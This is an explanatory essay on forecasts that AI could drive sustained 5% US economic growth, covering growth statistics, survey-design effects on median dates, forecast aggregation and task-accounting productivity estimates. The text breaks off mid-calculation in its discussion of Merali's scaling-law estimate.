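# Forecasts of sustained 5% economic growth from AI, and why experts' medians differ

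## What sustained 5% growth means, and how rare it is

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. US output has grown by about 2.4% a year over the past decade. Forecasters who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how it will change that rate. Some expect it to add a few tenths of a percentage point (an increase from 2% to 3% is one point). Others expect growth of 5% a year or more within a decade or two, and a few expect rates that no large economy has ever recorded.

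Five percent growth is a useful threshold because it is high but not absurd. The US has not sustained it since the 1960s, but other countries have. However, "5% growth" can describe several different events, some far more likely than others, so two people who give different dates for it may be forecasting different events.

### Output, productivity and the remainder

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Part of any rise in that total is only a rise in prices, so statisticians remove inflation, and what remains is real GDP. In FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDP) for United States*, a table from the data library of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, US real GDP stands at $23.36 trillion for 2024 and $23.85 trillion for 2025. Divide the second figure by the first and growth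 comes to 2.1%. (GDP leaves out benefits that carry no price, which matters for free AI tools.)

An economy can produce more because people work more hours or because they produce more per hour. Output per hour is called labour productivity, and output growth very nearly equals growth in hours plus growth in labour productivity. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics release *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output in the private nonfarm business sector grew by 2.7% a year from 2019 to 2025, while hours grew by 0.5% and labour productivity by 2.2%. The sector excludes farms, government, nonprofits and households, and its output has recently grown a little faster than GDP.

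On those numbers the 5% mark looks hard to reach. If hours keep growing at 0.5% a year, labour productivity has to grow by 4.5% a year, about twice its recent pace. Its fastest growth in the same BLS table was 2.7% a year, in 2000–2007. The 1990s boom is a slightly misleading precedent because, although output in the sector grew by 4.0% a year, productivity grew by only 2.2%, the same as recently. The extra growth came from hours, which rose by 1.7% a year, and an ageing country will find that hard to repeat. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic projections for the US Congress, expects the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036 (*The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides*, 2026). So nearly all of the acceleration would have to come from productivity. BLS counts only human hours, so an AI system that takes over somebody's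 job appears in these figures as higher productivity, not more labour.

Labour productivity also rises when firms simply give their workers more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) removes that effect. It is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of costs × capital growth + labour's share of costs × labour growth)

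For 2019–2025, the bracketed term is 1.6% and TFP growth is 1.0% (the missing 0.1 percentage point is due to rounding). Because TFP is a remainder, it includes the effects of everything else that changes, such as new technology and, as BLS notes, returns to scale and shifts of resources between uses.

Forecasts of TFP growth and GDP growth are not directly comparable. If AI adds one percentage point to TFP growth, GDP growth should rise by somewhat more than one point, because firms usually respond to higher productivity by investing more. A wave of data-centre building can also raise GDP by adding capital, even if TFP barely changes.

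### The historical record

Because growth compounds, output that grows at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 28 years at 2.5% and about 14 years at 5%. Over a 42-year working life, the economy grows to nearly three times its original size at 2.5% and nearly eight times at 5%.

US growth averaged less than 5% a year even during the postwar boom. The average from 1951 to 1973 was 4.06%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists, AI experts and other forecasters. Growth was faster over some shorter periods. Based on the annual levels in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*, only four of the five-year periods starting in 1945 or later averaged at least 5% a year, and all four fell between 1960 and 1968. The last, from 1963 to 1968, averaged 5.3%.

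No five-year period since then has come very close to 5%. Growth averaged 4.6% in the recovery of 1982–1987 and 4.3% in the internet boom of 1995–2000. The last three-year period to average at least 5% was 1982–1985, at 5.3%, but it started at the bottom of a recession, and counting from 1981 lowers the average to 3.5%. No postwar ten-year period has averaged 5%. The best, 1958–1968, averaged 4.9%. The 1960s, at 4.3%, were the last calendar decade above 3.5%, although the ten years from 1991 to 2001 also averaged slightly more than 3.5%.

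Sustained 5% growth is less rare outside the US. Japan managed it from the 1950s into the early 1970s, and South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and China each did so for decades. Potlogea and Ho (2025) note in *AI and explosive growth redux*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, that East Asian economies grew by about 12% a year at their peak. But all of these countries started far behind, so they could import machines and methods that richer countries had already developed, and move farm workers into factories where each of them produced far more. The US has much less to copy. The East Asian record is good evidence that a society can build, train and reorganise fast enough to grow at 5% or more, but weak evidence about where a country that already leads would find the new methods to keep that up. Optimists expect AI to provide them.

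### Choices that define the milestone

World output usually grows faster than US output because poorer countries are still catching up, so 5% growth is a smaller departure from normal for the world than for the US. It also matters whether the 5% refers to total output or output per person. *U.S. Economic Growth* (Motahar, 2025) tabulates official data showing that US growth in 1961–1970 was 4.27% in total but only 2.96% per person. In 2011–2020 it was 1.90% in total and 1.20% per person. Population growth therefore supplied about 1.3 percentage points in the 1960s and about 0.7 in the 2010s. With the population growing as slowly as it did in the 2010s, total growth of 5% would mean more than 4% per person, compared with about 3% in the 1960s. The same rate of total growth would thus require faster growth per person today than it did then.

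Quarterly figures are nearly useless for judging whether growth is sustained. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates that US output grew at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.5% in the fourth (*GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income*, 2026). Annual figures are better but still noisy. CBO gives only about a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%. Growth has reached 5% in four years since 1973 (1976, 1978, 1984 and 2021), none of which was part of a five-year run at that rate.

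Karger and colleagues dealt with the problem by asking for annualised growth over five years, which for the first of their periods is

(real GDP in 2030 / real GDP in 2025)^(1/5) − 1

This is the constant yearly rate that would take output from its first level to its last. A rate of 5% over five years can include a bad year only if the others make up for it. If one year has zero growth, the other four must average 6.3%. The choice of starting year can still distort the rate. US growth averaged 3.3% a year from 2020 to 2025 but 2.4% from 2019 to 2025, because the pandemic had depressed output in 2020.

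A forecaster must also decide whether the growth has to come from AI. Most survey questions are about actual growth from any cause, so forecasters also have to account for ageing, wars and tariffs. If AI added 2.5 points a year but growth from everything else slowed to 2%, the economy would still miss 5%. Turning a forecast of AI's contribution into a forecast of total growth requires adding a baseline, and baselines differ. To reach 5%, AI would have to add 2.5 points to a baseline of 2.5%, or 3.2 points to the 1.8% that CBO projects for 2027–2036.

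Writers on AI commonly use growth thresholds of 5%, 10% and 30% a year, and a person can think 5% quite likely and 30% close to impossible without contradiction. At 10%, output doubles in about seven years, and at 30% in under three. Potlogea and Ho reserve the term "explosive growth" for world output growing by more than 30% a year, which some growth models produce when AI replaces most labour.

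### How a one-year peak misleads

A question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, shows how a forecast for the wrong time period can mislead. Since July 2020, Metaculus' *What will be the highest level of annual GDP growth* (2020) has collected forecasts of US growth in its best single year before 2030. In December 2024 the median (the value that users thought growth was as likely to exceed as to fall below) was 6.13%. A reader looking for optimism about AI could easily mistake this for a forecast of growth above 5% this decade.

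But the window includes 2021, when US output rose by 6.15% as the economy reopened. Output had fallen by 2.1% in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, so growth averaged less than 2% over the two years. The median almost exactly matched the 2021 figure, which statisticians had published years earlier. In November 2025 the median on Metaculus was still close to it, at 6.05%; an earlier edition of the official data puts growth in 2021 at 6.06%.

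The forecast's information about the future is in its upper tail. In the December 2024 copy, a quarter of the probability lay above 7.26% and 4.3% of it lay above 30%. The outcome could no longer be as low as the lower quartile, 5.59%, unless a large revision cut the figure for 2021. Presumably some users entered a number early on and never updated it, which is plausible for a question with only 67 forecasters. On the same platform, the median forecast for average US growth over 2026–2028 was 2.26% in November 2025, according to the listing under Metaculus' *What will real GDP growth be in the United States* (2022). The two medians are almost four points apart, but the difference can be explained without any disagreement about AI.

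A companion question, *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high*, mistakenly uses 8.7%, the growth rate for 1950, as the all-time record to beat. Output grew by 18.9% in 1942, as the country armed for war.

### Level effects, growth effects and the 27% yardstick

Suppose that AI makes every firm 10% more productive and then stops improving. Growth rises while firms adopt the technology, then returns to its old rate once they all have, leaving output permanently 10% higher than it would have been. This is a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself, and it requires a process that keeps producing improvements, such as AI that speeds up research. Much of the academic literature is about level effects. Potlogea and Ho cite the economist Daron Acemoglu for the view that AI will raise US GDP by less than 2% over ten years. A projection by Arnon, summarised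 by Karger and colleagues, puts the gain at 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

To compare claims of this kind with a 5% growth rate, one has to convert the rate into a level. Take an economy that would otherwise grow at 2.5% a year, which is also the median economist's forecast for the US in Karger and colleagues' survey, and let it grow at 5% for ten years instead. Output multiplies by 1.05^10 ≈ 1.629 where it would have multiplied by 1.025^10 ≈ 1.280. The ratio is

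(1.05 / 1.025)^10 ≈ 1.27

so output ends up about 27% above its former path. For the US, starting from 2025, that means $38.8 trillion a year instead of $30.5 trillion, and the difference exceeds a third of everything the country produced in 2025. A level effect of 2% covers less than a tenth of the distance. The yardstick is also on the lenient side: the economists who gave 2.5% already had AI in mind, and from CBO's 1.8% the required gain is 36%.

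| Annual growth | Years to double | Output after ten years, against a 2.5% path | Point of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 39 | 7% lower | CBO's projection for 2027–2036 |
| 2.5% | 28 | the same | Median economist, Karger and colleagues |
| 3.5% | 20 | 10% higher | US, 1991–2001 |
| 5% | 14 | 27% higher | US, last over five years in 1963–1968 (5.3%) |
| 10% | 7 | 2.0 times as high | Somewhat below East Asia's peak rates |
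| 30% | 2.6 | 10.8 times as high | Explosive growth |

How fast the gain arrives matters as much as its size. If the same 27% gain is spread over 25 years, growth rises from 2.5% to only about 3.5%. If it takes five years, growth averages 7.6% and then falls back. A five-year milestone is easier to meet than the ten-year yardstick because it requires a gain of only 13%, though the gain must come within those five years. An economy could meet it through a level effect alone and then return permanently to 2.5% growth. A forecaster who expects a large but slow gain could therefore consistently predict that growth will never reach 5%.

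## How a probability forecast becomes a median date

Most forecasters consider 5% growth possible but not certain, and they spread its probability unevenly over the coming decades. A median date reduces that spread to a single year. As a result, two forecasters can report dates decades apart when their beliefs are nearly identical, or the same year when their beliefs are quite different.

A probability forecast divides 100% among the possible outcomes, and percentiles summarize that division. A forecaster whose 10th percentile for growth is 1% sees a 10% chance of growth below 1%. The 50th percentile is the median, and the 90th leaves a 10% chance of anything higher. A forecaster who gives 1%, 2.5% and 5% for these percentiles sees a 10% chance of growth above 5%, while one with the same median but a 90th percentile of 3% sees almost no chance of it. Karger and colleagues asked the experts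 in their survey for all three percentiles.

### Growth in a period, or the year of arrival

Researchers can ask forecasters how fast the economy will grow in a fixed period, such as 2045–2049, or in what year growth will first average 5%. An answer to the first question gives only a lower limit on the probability that growth will have reached 5% by the end of the period. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to growth above 5% in 2045–2049, the chance that the economy has met the milestone by the end of 2049 must be at least 10%. It could be much higher, because growth might reach 5% in the 2030s and then fall back, as it would after a level effect.

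An extreme case is a forecaster who gives every five-year period from 2027 onwards an independent 10% chance of 5% growth. Their median growth forecast is below 5% for every period. But the chance that at least one of the first seven periods reaches 5% is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%, so their median arrival date falls in 2057–2061. Real forecasters don't treat the periods as independent, since most reasons for doubting 5% growth in the 2030s also apply to the 2040s. If either every period reaches 5% or none does, the chance of ever reaching 5% stays at 10% and there is no median date. Turning period forecasts into a date therefore requires an assumption about how the periods are connected, which respondents normally haven't supplied.

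(The date also needs a convention. A five-year run from 2035 to 2039 could count as arriving in 2035 or in 2039. The examples below use the first year of the run.)

### The wording of the question

An interviewer can ask when an event will happen by naming a year and asking for a probability (the "fixed-years" form), or by naming a probability and asking for a year (the "fixed-probabilities" form). Each answer is a point on the forecaster's cumulative distribution, the curve that gives the chance that the event will have happened by each year. A consistent forecaster would describe the same curve either way.

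AI researchers apparently give different forecasts depending on the form of the question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 of them in the autumn of 2023 and randomly assigned each person one of the two forms. One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Answers in the fixed-probabilities form put a 50% chance of it 17 years away, while answers in the fixed-years form put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulates the raw answers, which show a similar gap. The median respondent said the chance would reach 50% in 20 years when asked for the date. When respondents were instead asked for the chance within a given number of years, the median answer was 30% for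 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports this effect in every prediction question of a 2016 survey of AI researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the fixed-probabilities form made timelines 57% shorter in a 2019 survey. The effect isn't limited to experts, since the research group AI Impacts (2017) found the same pattern among workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

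These comparisons are between random groups, so they don't strictly prove that any one person would contradict themselves. Economic surveys come closer to showing that. In *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024) asked American households for probability forecasts in two ways, by having them spread probability over preset ranges and by building the question around scenarios. The same person's inflation forecast changed with the design, and their unemployment forecast also changed, but less.

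Nobody knows which form gives more accurate AI forecasts. Grace and colleagues weighted them equally to get their headline year of 2047. But for 5% growth, there is a decent argument for fixed years. If someone sees an 80% chance that the event will ever happen, there is no year by which the chance reaches 90%. In the fixed-probabilities form, they have to enter an implausibly large number or pretend to be more confident than they are, while in the fixed-years form they can enter a low probability. This explains at most part of the gap in the AI surveys, because it should matter most for the 90% question and the gap is already wide at 50%.

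The description of the milestone can matter even more than the form of the question. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines would be able to carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, a milestone that sounds almost the same as every task. The combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. They do not know why. The respondents had just thought through several specific jobs, which may have made the difficulties more vivid, and only the tasks question included the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues also suggest that people read "automation" as requiring firms to adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only feasibility. Economic growth does require adoption, so forecasting a date for 5% growth takes more than a date for feasibility.

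### Capability, lag and the chance that growth gets there

An arrival date for AI-driven growth can be split into three parts:

- F(t), the chance that sufficiently capable AI has arrived by year t;
- L, the lag in years between that arrival and the start of 5% growth;
- q, the chance that growth ever reaches 5%, given that the capability arrives.

For growth to have reached 5% by year t, the capability must have arrived at least L years earlier, and the economy must be one in which the capability is enough. So

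chance of 5% growth by year t = q × F(t − L)

and the median date is the year in which this equals one half, or equivalently the year in which F(t − L) = 1/(2q).

Two hypothetical forecasters both put the probability that the capability arrives within t years of 2027 at F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/8). The chance that it is still missing halves every eight years, so their shared median for the capability is 2035. The optimist thinks growth will very probably follow (q = 0.9), and quickly (L = 3 years). For growth to reach a 50% probability, the capability must reach 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, which takes 9.4 years. Adding the lag gives 12.4 years, or about 2039. The cautious forecaster has q = 0.6 and L = 10, so the capability must reach 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, which takes 20.7 years. The lag brings the total to 30.7 years, or about 2058.

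So they are 18 years apart without any disagreement about AI. The lag accounts for only seven of those years. The other eleven come from q, whose effect is very uneven:

| Chance q that growth ever reaches 5% | Median date, 3-year lag | Median date, 10-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2038 | 2045 |
| 0.90 | 2039 | 2046 |
| 0.75 | 2043 | 2050 |
| 0.60 | 2051 | 2058 |
| 0.51 | 2075 | 2082 |
| Below 0.50 | none | none |

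Lowering q from 1 to 0.9 delays the median date by about a year, but lowering it from 0.6 to 0.51 delays it by about 25 years. If q is below 0.5, there is no median date, because the chance of 5% growth stays below 50% even if the capability is certain to have arrived. Two forecasters who put q at 0.51 and 0.49 hardly disagree, yet with a ten-year lag the first has a median date of 2082 and the second has none.

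Beliefs about AI progress also affect the median date, and they affect it more when q is low. If both forecasters expect the capability to take twice as long, with a median of 16 years instead of eight, the optimist's date moves to about 2049 and the cautious forecaster's to about 2078. The gap between them widens from 18 years to 30, although both made the same change. With a low q, the median date comes only when the capability is nearly certain to have arrived, which takes much longer when progress is slow.

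For simplicity, the formula treats the lag as a known number and ignores growth from causes other than AI, and in the example the capability is sure to arrive eventually. The formula also treats L and q as separate, which is probably its least realistic simplification. Slow adoption delays the gains and spreads them out, and even a large gain may never lift growth to 5% if it is spread over decades. A forecaster who expects adoption to be that gradual should have a lower q as well as a longer lag.

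### What happens to the "never" answers

Survey designers often avoid the problem of missing dates by asking people to assume that the event happens, which removes q from the formula. In the example, the optimist's median given that 5% growth arrives is 2038 and the cautious forecaster's is 2045, so the gap between them shrinks from 18 years to seven. A much more sceptical person, with q = 0.2 and a three-year lag, would also say 2038. Comparing that conditional date with the optimist's unconditional median of 2039 would make the sceptic look more bullish than the optimist.

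The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains an example about AI itself rather than growth. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional across essentially all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming the panel does agree before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Linear interpolation puts that year at roughly 2057, though this is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers. The institute's text states the condition, but its heading says only that experts expect AGI by 2050. A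 difference of about seven years is tolerable. For 5% growth, where many people's q may be far below 0.8, ignoring the condition could cause a much larger error.

Dropping the "never" answers from a group has a similar effect. Suppose five of nine economists give median dates of 2035, 2040, 2045, 2055 and 2070, and the other four say never. If "never" counts as later than any date, the group's median is 2070. Deleting the nevers changes it to 2045. Now suppose the economist who said 2070 becomes more pessimistic and switches to never. The full group no longer has a median date, because most of its members expect sustained 5% growth never to happen. But the median of the four remaining dates is between 2040 and 2045, so the published forecast moves earlier even though the group has become more pessimistic.

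Counting answers of "never" as very late dates works for a median but badly distorts a mean. In Adamczewski's tabulation, AI researchers were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that labour had been fully automated. Their median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people entered enormous numbers, quite possibly to mean "never".

### Combining forecasters

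The most common way to summarise a group's dates is to take the median of the individual medians. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, for example, defines its aggregate this way. The main alternative is to average everyone's probabilities for each year into a pooled distribution, sometimes called a linear pool, and take the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The two methods can disagree in either direction. Take groups of three forecasters who share the capability forecast above and a three-year lag, and who differ only in q. Pooling them amounts to averaging their values of q:

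| The three values of q | Median of the individual medians | The same, after dropping "never" | Median of the pooled distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 2039 | 2039 | 2051 |
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | never | 2039 | 2055 |

In the top row, one committed sceptic does not affect the median of medians but delays the pooled date by twelve years. In the bottom row, the median of medians is "never" because two of the three forecasters put the chance of sustained 5% growth slightly below 50%. The pooled forecast still gives a date because the optimist is much surer than they are. Removing the "never" answers makes the two groups look identical.

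Forecasts of growth in a fixed period raise the same choice, which can greatly change the probability of growth above 5%. Suppose one forecaster expects growth of 2%, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 1% and 3%, and another expects 6%, with percentiles of 5% and 7%. Averaging the percentiles gives a median of 4%, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 3% and 5%, so growth has a 10% chance of exceeding 5%. The first forecaster gives almost no chance to growth above 5% and the second gives 90%, so averaging the probabilities gives about 45%, even though both combined forecasts have a mean of 4%.

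Karger and colleagues' main results use the median of each percentile across respondents, which behaves much like averaging the percentiles. They also fitted a distribution to each person's answers and pooled the distributions. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2045–2049, assuming rapid AI progress, the 90th percentile is 7.0% with the first method and 8.43% with the second.

Karger and colleagues prefer the separate medians on grounds of accuracy, citing *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013). Quantiles include medians and other percentiles. Lichtendahl and his co-authors proved that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles always give forecasts with the same mean, and that averaging quantiles always gives the narrower forecast. When they tested both methods on GDP growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey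 of Professional Forecasters, a long-running panel of US economists, the evidence favoured averaging quantiles.

There is also a theoretical objection to pooling. A set of forecasts is calibrated if, for example, the events that it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, showed that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated, because it is underconfident. If two forecasters have independent evidence for an event and put it at 70% and 80%, someone who had seen all the evidence might reasonably say 90%, but the average is 75%. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) adds that pools become more underconfident as their members' views move further apart, which is a concern here because views on AI and growth are so divided. Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to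 adjust the pooled probabilities with a curve fitted to past results. If the curve leaves 50% unchanged, the pooled median date stays the same and only the earlier and later percentiles move. But there is no record of past AI-driven growth booms to fit the curve to.

Averaging experts' quantiles can also produce inaccurate forecasts. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies in which experts had given percentiles for uncertain quantities. In 28 of them, a standard test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the averaged quantiles were statistically accurate. If they had been accurate in all 49 studies, one would expect two or three rejections.

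These results conflict less than they appear to. Professional forecasters of next year's GDP mostly share a picture of the economy and differ by a few tenths of a point, so their differences are largely noise, and a method that averages them out should do well. Forecasters of AI-driven growth may disagree about what kind of economy will exist. Adamczewski found a similar split over the full automation of labour: for 2080 and 2100, the researchers' probabilities formed one large cluster near zero and another near one. A forecast midway between two such camps confidently predicts something that neither expects. The evidence from GDP forecasting is therefore a fairly good reason to use medians for the group's central growth rate, but a much weaker reason to use them for the chance of passing 5%. For that chance, the pooled figure seems safer, although it is probably not extreme enough.

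Adamczewski used median aggregation for his own chart, with "very low" confidence in that choice, and advises against publishing the median year alone. He would give the years by which the chance reaches 20% and 80%. For 5% growth, a forecaster with q below 0.8 has no 80% year, but can still give a probability for any fixed date. In the worked example, the optimist gives a 74% chance of 5% growth by 2050 and the cautious forecaster gives 41%. The two people with q = 0.51 and q = 0.49 give 34% and 33%, although their median dates were 2082 and never.

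## Estimates that add up AI's effect task by task

Most of the cautious forecasts of AI's economic effect multiply three estimates: how much of the economy's work AI could do, how much of that work firms will hand over to it, and how much they will save. The product is the extra output possible with the same workers and machines. The productivity economists Haskel and Corrado call this method "task accounting" and describe it as the prevailing one, but the published estimates they cite range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year.

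### From one task to the whole economy

The method rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If one activity becomes slightly more efficient, the economy's total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the efficiency gain times the activity's share of total costs. For example, if bookkeeping makes up 10% of an economy's costs and new software makes it 2% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2%. The estimate doesn't depend on what the bookkeepers do with the time they save. In a competitive economy, wages already reflect what a worker could add elsewhere, so moving a few people between jobs hardly changes total output.

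Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes, and only if prices match costs. It gives the effect on total factor productivity (TFP), so growth from any extra investment is additional. It covers cheaper production of existing goods but not new goods.

The restriction to small changes matters a lot for AI. Suppose bookkeeping takes 10% of spending and becomes 90% cheaper. The simple multiplication gives a gain of 9%. If the economy always needs the same mix of tasks, total costs fall by 9% and output can rise by 9.9%. But if customers buy so much more bookkeeping that it still takes 10% of spending, output rises by 26%. In the fixed-mix case, even free bookkeeping would raise output by only 11%, because the other 90% of the work costs as much as before.

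### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that he first circulated in 2024, applied the theorem with four inputs:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that firms automate × saving in labour cost × labour's share of costs

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

The share of tasks exposed to AI, multiplied by the fraction of those that are automated, gives the share of all tasks that AI affects within the decade, which is 4.6%. The labour saving on each affected task, multiplied by labour's share of the task's cost, gives a 15% fall in its total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

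*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) describes where these numbers come from. The 19.9% is from Eloundou and colleagues, who counted a task as exposed if a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could greatly reduce the time it takes. The 23% is from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision (software that interprets images). They estimated that at current costs US firms would find AI worthwhile for only that share of the tasks it could do. The 27% is the average of two experiments' results, one with customer-service agents and one with professionals doing written work.

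In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu defended the low share of affected tasks by excluding, for now, jobs that deal with the physical world, such as construction, and mainly social jobs, such as psychiatry.

Acemoglu's figure has changed slightly. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator for this formula, lists a labour share of 53.5%, which gives a TFP gain of 0.66%. Acemoglu then lowers the estimate because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and judge, and he expects AI to save less on work that depends on context. In June 2026 he still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over a decade, with GDP rising by 1% to 1.5%, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026). The 27% yardstick for ten years of 5% growth is about twenty times that GDP gain.

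### Other inputs, other answers

Aghion and Bunel kept the formula and the labour share but raised the other three inputs:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068

That is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's result. Each input is at most about three times his, but the gap is larger because the inputs are multiplied together.

Their criticism of the 23% is persuasive. Using that figure for the whole decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper, and applies a finding about computer vision to every kind of AI. In Svanberg and colleagues' model, the share worth automating reaches about 50% after ten years if computing costs fall by 22% a year, as they recently have, and about 80% if costs halve every year.

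The 60% exposure estimate probably shouldn't be combined with the 40% saving. The exposure estimate comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, which counts far more work as exposed, while the saving was measured in experiments on programming, writing and customer service, where AI is unusually useful. AI presumably helps less with the extra tasks that a broader definition of exposure includes. Aghion and Bunel's range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year is wide enough to include Acemoglu's estimate.

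They also tried a method that needs no task data. Annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe during the electricity wave of the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the US during the computer boom after 1995. If AI has a similar effect, it would add about 0.8 to 1.3 points to annual productivity growth. Haskel instead treats AI as investment in software, research and other intangible assets. MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that hosted him, reports his central estimate as up to one point a year for the US and about 0.3 for Europe.

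One of the institutional estimates summarised in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) is Arnon's for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon doubled the exposed share to about 40% of GDP but kept the 23%, so AI affects roughly a tenth of the economy. He assumes that the labour saving starts at 25% and grows to 40% over several decades, and that adoption is gradual, so he projects a gain of only 1.5% by 2035. His projected gain of 3.7% by 2075 is close to the most that is possible with his inputs, since 40% of a tenth of GDP is 4%.

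Filippucci, Gal and Schief at the OECD estimated the gain industry by industry and then modelled how the industries affect one another. Productivity gains in one industry lower costs for its customers. But industries that gain little from AI become relatively expensive and take up a larger share of spending, which lowers average productivity growth. Their 2024 estimate for the US was 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year of TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. A 2025 extension to the G7 countries raised the top of the labour productivity range to 1.3 points for the US and Britain, with gains up to 50% smaller in some other members. In January 2026, Schief put the US TFP gain at 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to *"AI로 향후 10년간 노동생산성 연 1.8%P 상승"…화이트칼라 타격* (권, 2026), a Korean newspaper report from the American Economic Association's annual meeting.

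At the same meeting, Peter McCrory, an economist at the AI company Anthropic, estimated that applying current models across the economy would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post that compares the company's estimates with Acemoglu's, reports that they are based on data about how people use its model Claude and gives a range of 0.7 to 1.8 points. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high number, and McCrory acknowledged that his could be too high because of bottlenecks at work, or too low if AI keeps improving.

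Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Kodnani estimate that AI could eventually automate about 25% of labour tasks in advanced economies, which would add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years once adoption is widespread. That figure is among the most widely quoted, but they add only 0.4 points to their US growth forecast by 2034. They add less because ordinary forecasts already include some technological progress, which the full 1.5 points would partly count twice, and because they expect underlying productivity growth to slow. Adding an AI estimate to a 2.5% baseline risks the same double counting.

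### How investment and industry links enlarge the gain

Cunningham reports that Aghion and Bunel multiply a TFP gain by about 1.5 to get the long-run rise in labour productivity, which allows for the extra investment that follows the gain. The ratio between the OECD's two ranges is nearly the same. With that multiplier, reaching the 27% yardstick would take a TFP gain of about 17%.

Aghion and Bunel's estimate falls short even with every input at the top of its range, which gives 12.4%, or about 19% after investment. To reach 17% with their exposure figure, firms would have to automate every exposed task within the decade and save half the labour cost on each.

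Links between industries can increase the total gain. When design work gets cheaper, carmakers' costs fall, in addition to any savings in their own factories. Hulten's theorem accounts for this by weighting each industry's efficiency gain by the industry's sales relative to GDP. These weights add up to more than one because firms sell to each other. If every firm spent half its revenue on other firms' products, total sales would be twice GDP, and a 1% efficiency gain in every industry would raise the economy's TFP by 2%.

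Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, built both effects into a model of the whole economy. They assumed, rather than estimated, that AI directly adds 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, which alone compounds to 16%. Investment at a multiplier of 1.5 would raise that to about 25%. With links between industries also included, GDP in their model is almost 30% higher after ten years.

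That would raise average growth from 2.5% to about 5.2% for a decade, above the 5% yardstick, without any AI that replaces most workers. But the result depends heavily on the assumed 1.5 points, which Aldasoro and colleagues based partly on Goldman Sachs's estimate. As Cunningham quotes it, that estimate is for labour productivity, which normally includes the effect of extra capital. The BIS model applies the 1.5 points to each industry's total factor productivity and then adds more capital, so it may count some of the same investment twice.

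### The scaling-law estimate

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, estimates a productivity gain of about 20% over a decade, using what looks like Acemoglu's formula. He recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, gave them professional tasks averaging about 26 minutes, and randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of 13 language models. Participants received a fixed payment for acceptable work, so faster workers earned more per minute. Access to AI raised earnings per minute by 81%, three times the gain Acemoglu used.

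Participants with newer models also finished sooner. Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. ("Scaling law" here means a regular relationship between a model's release date or computing power and the time saved.) Merali projected this trend five years ahead and used the midpoint of the decade as its average:

1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 ≈ 1.75

That makes workers 175% more productive than without AI. He then multiplied:

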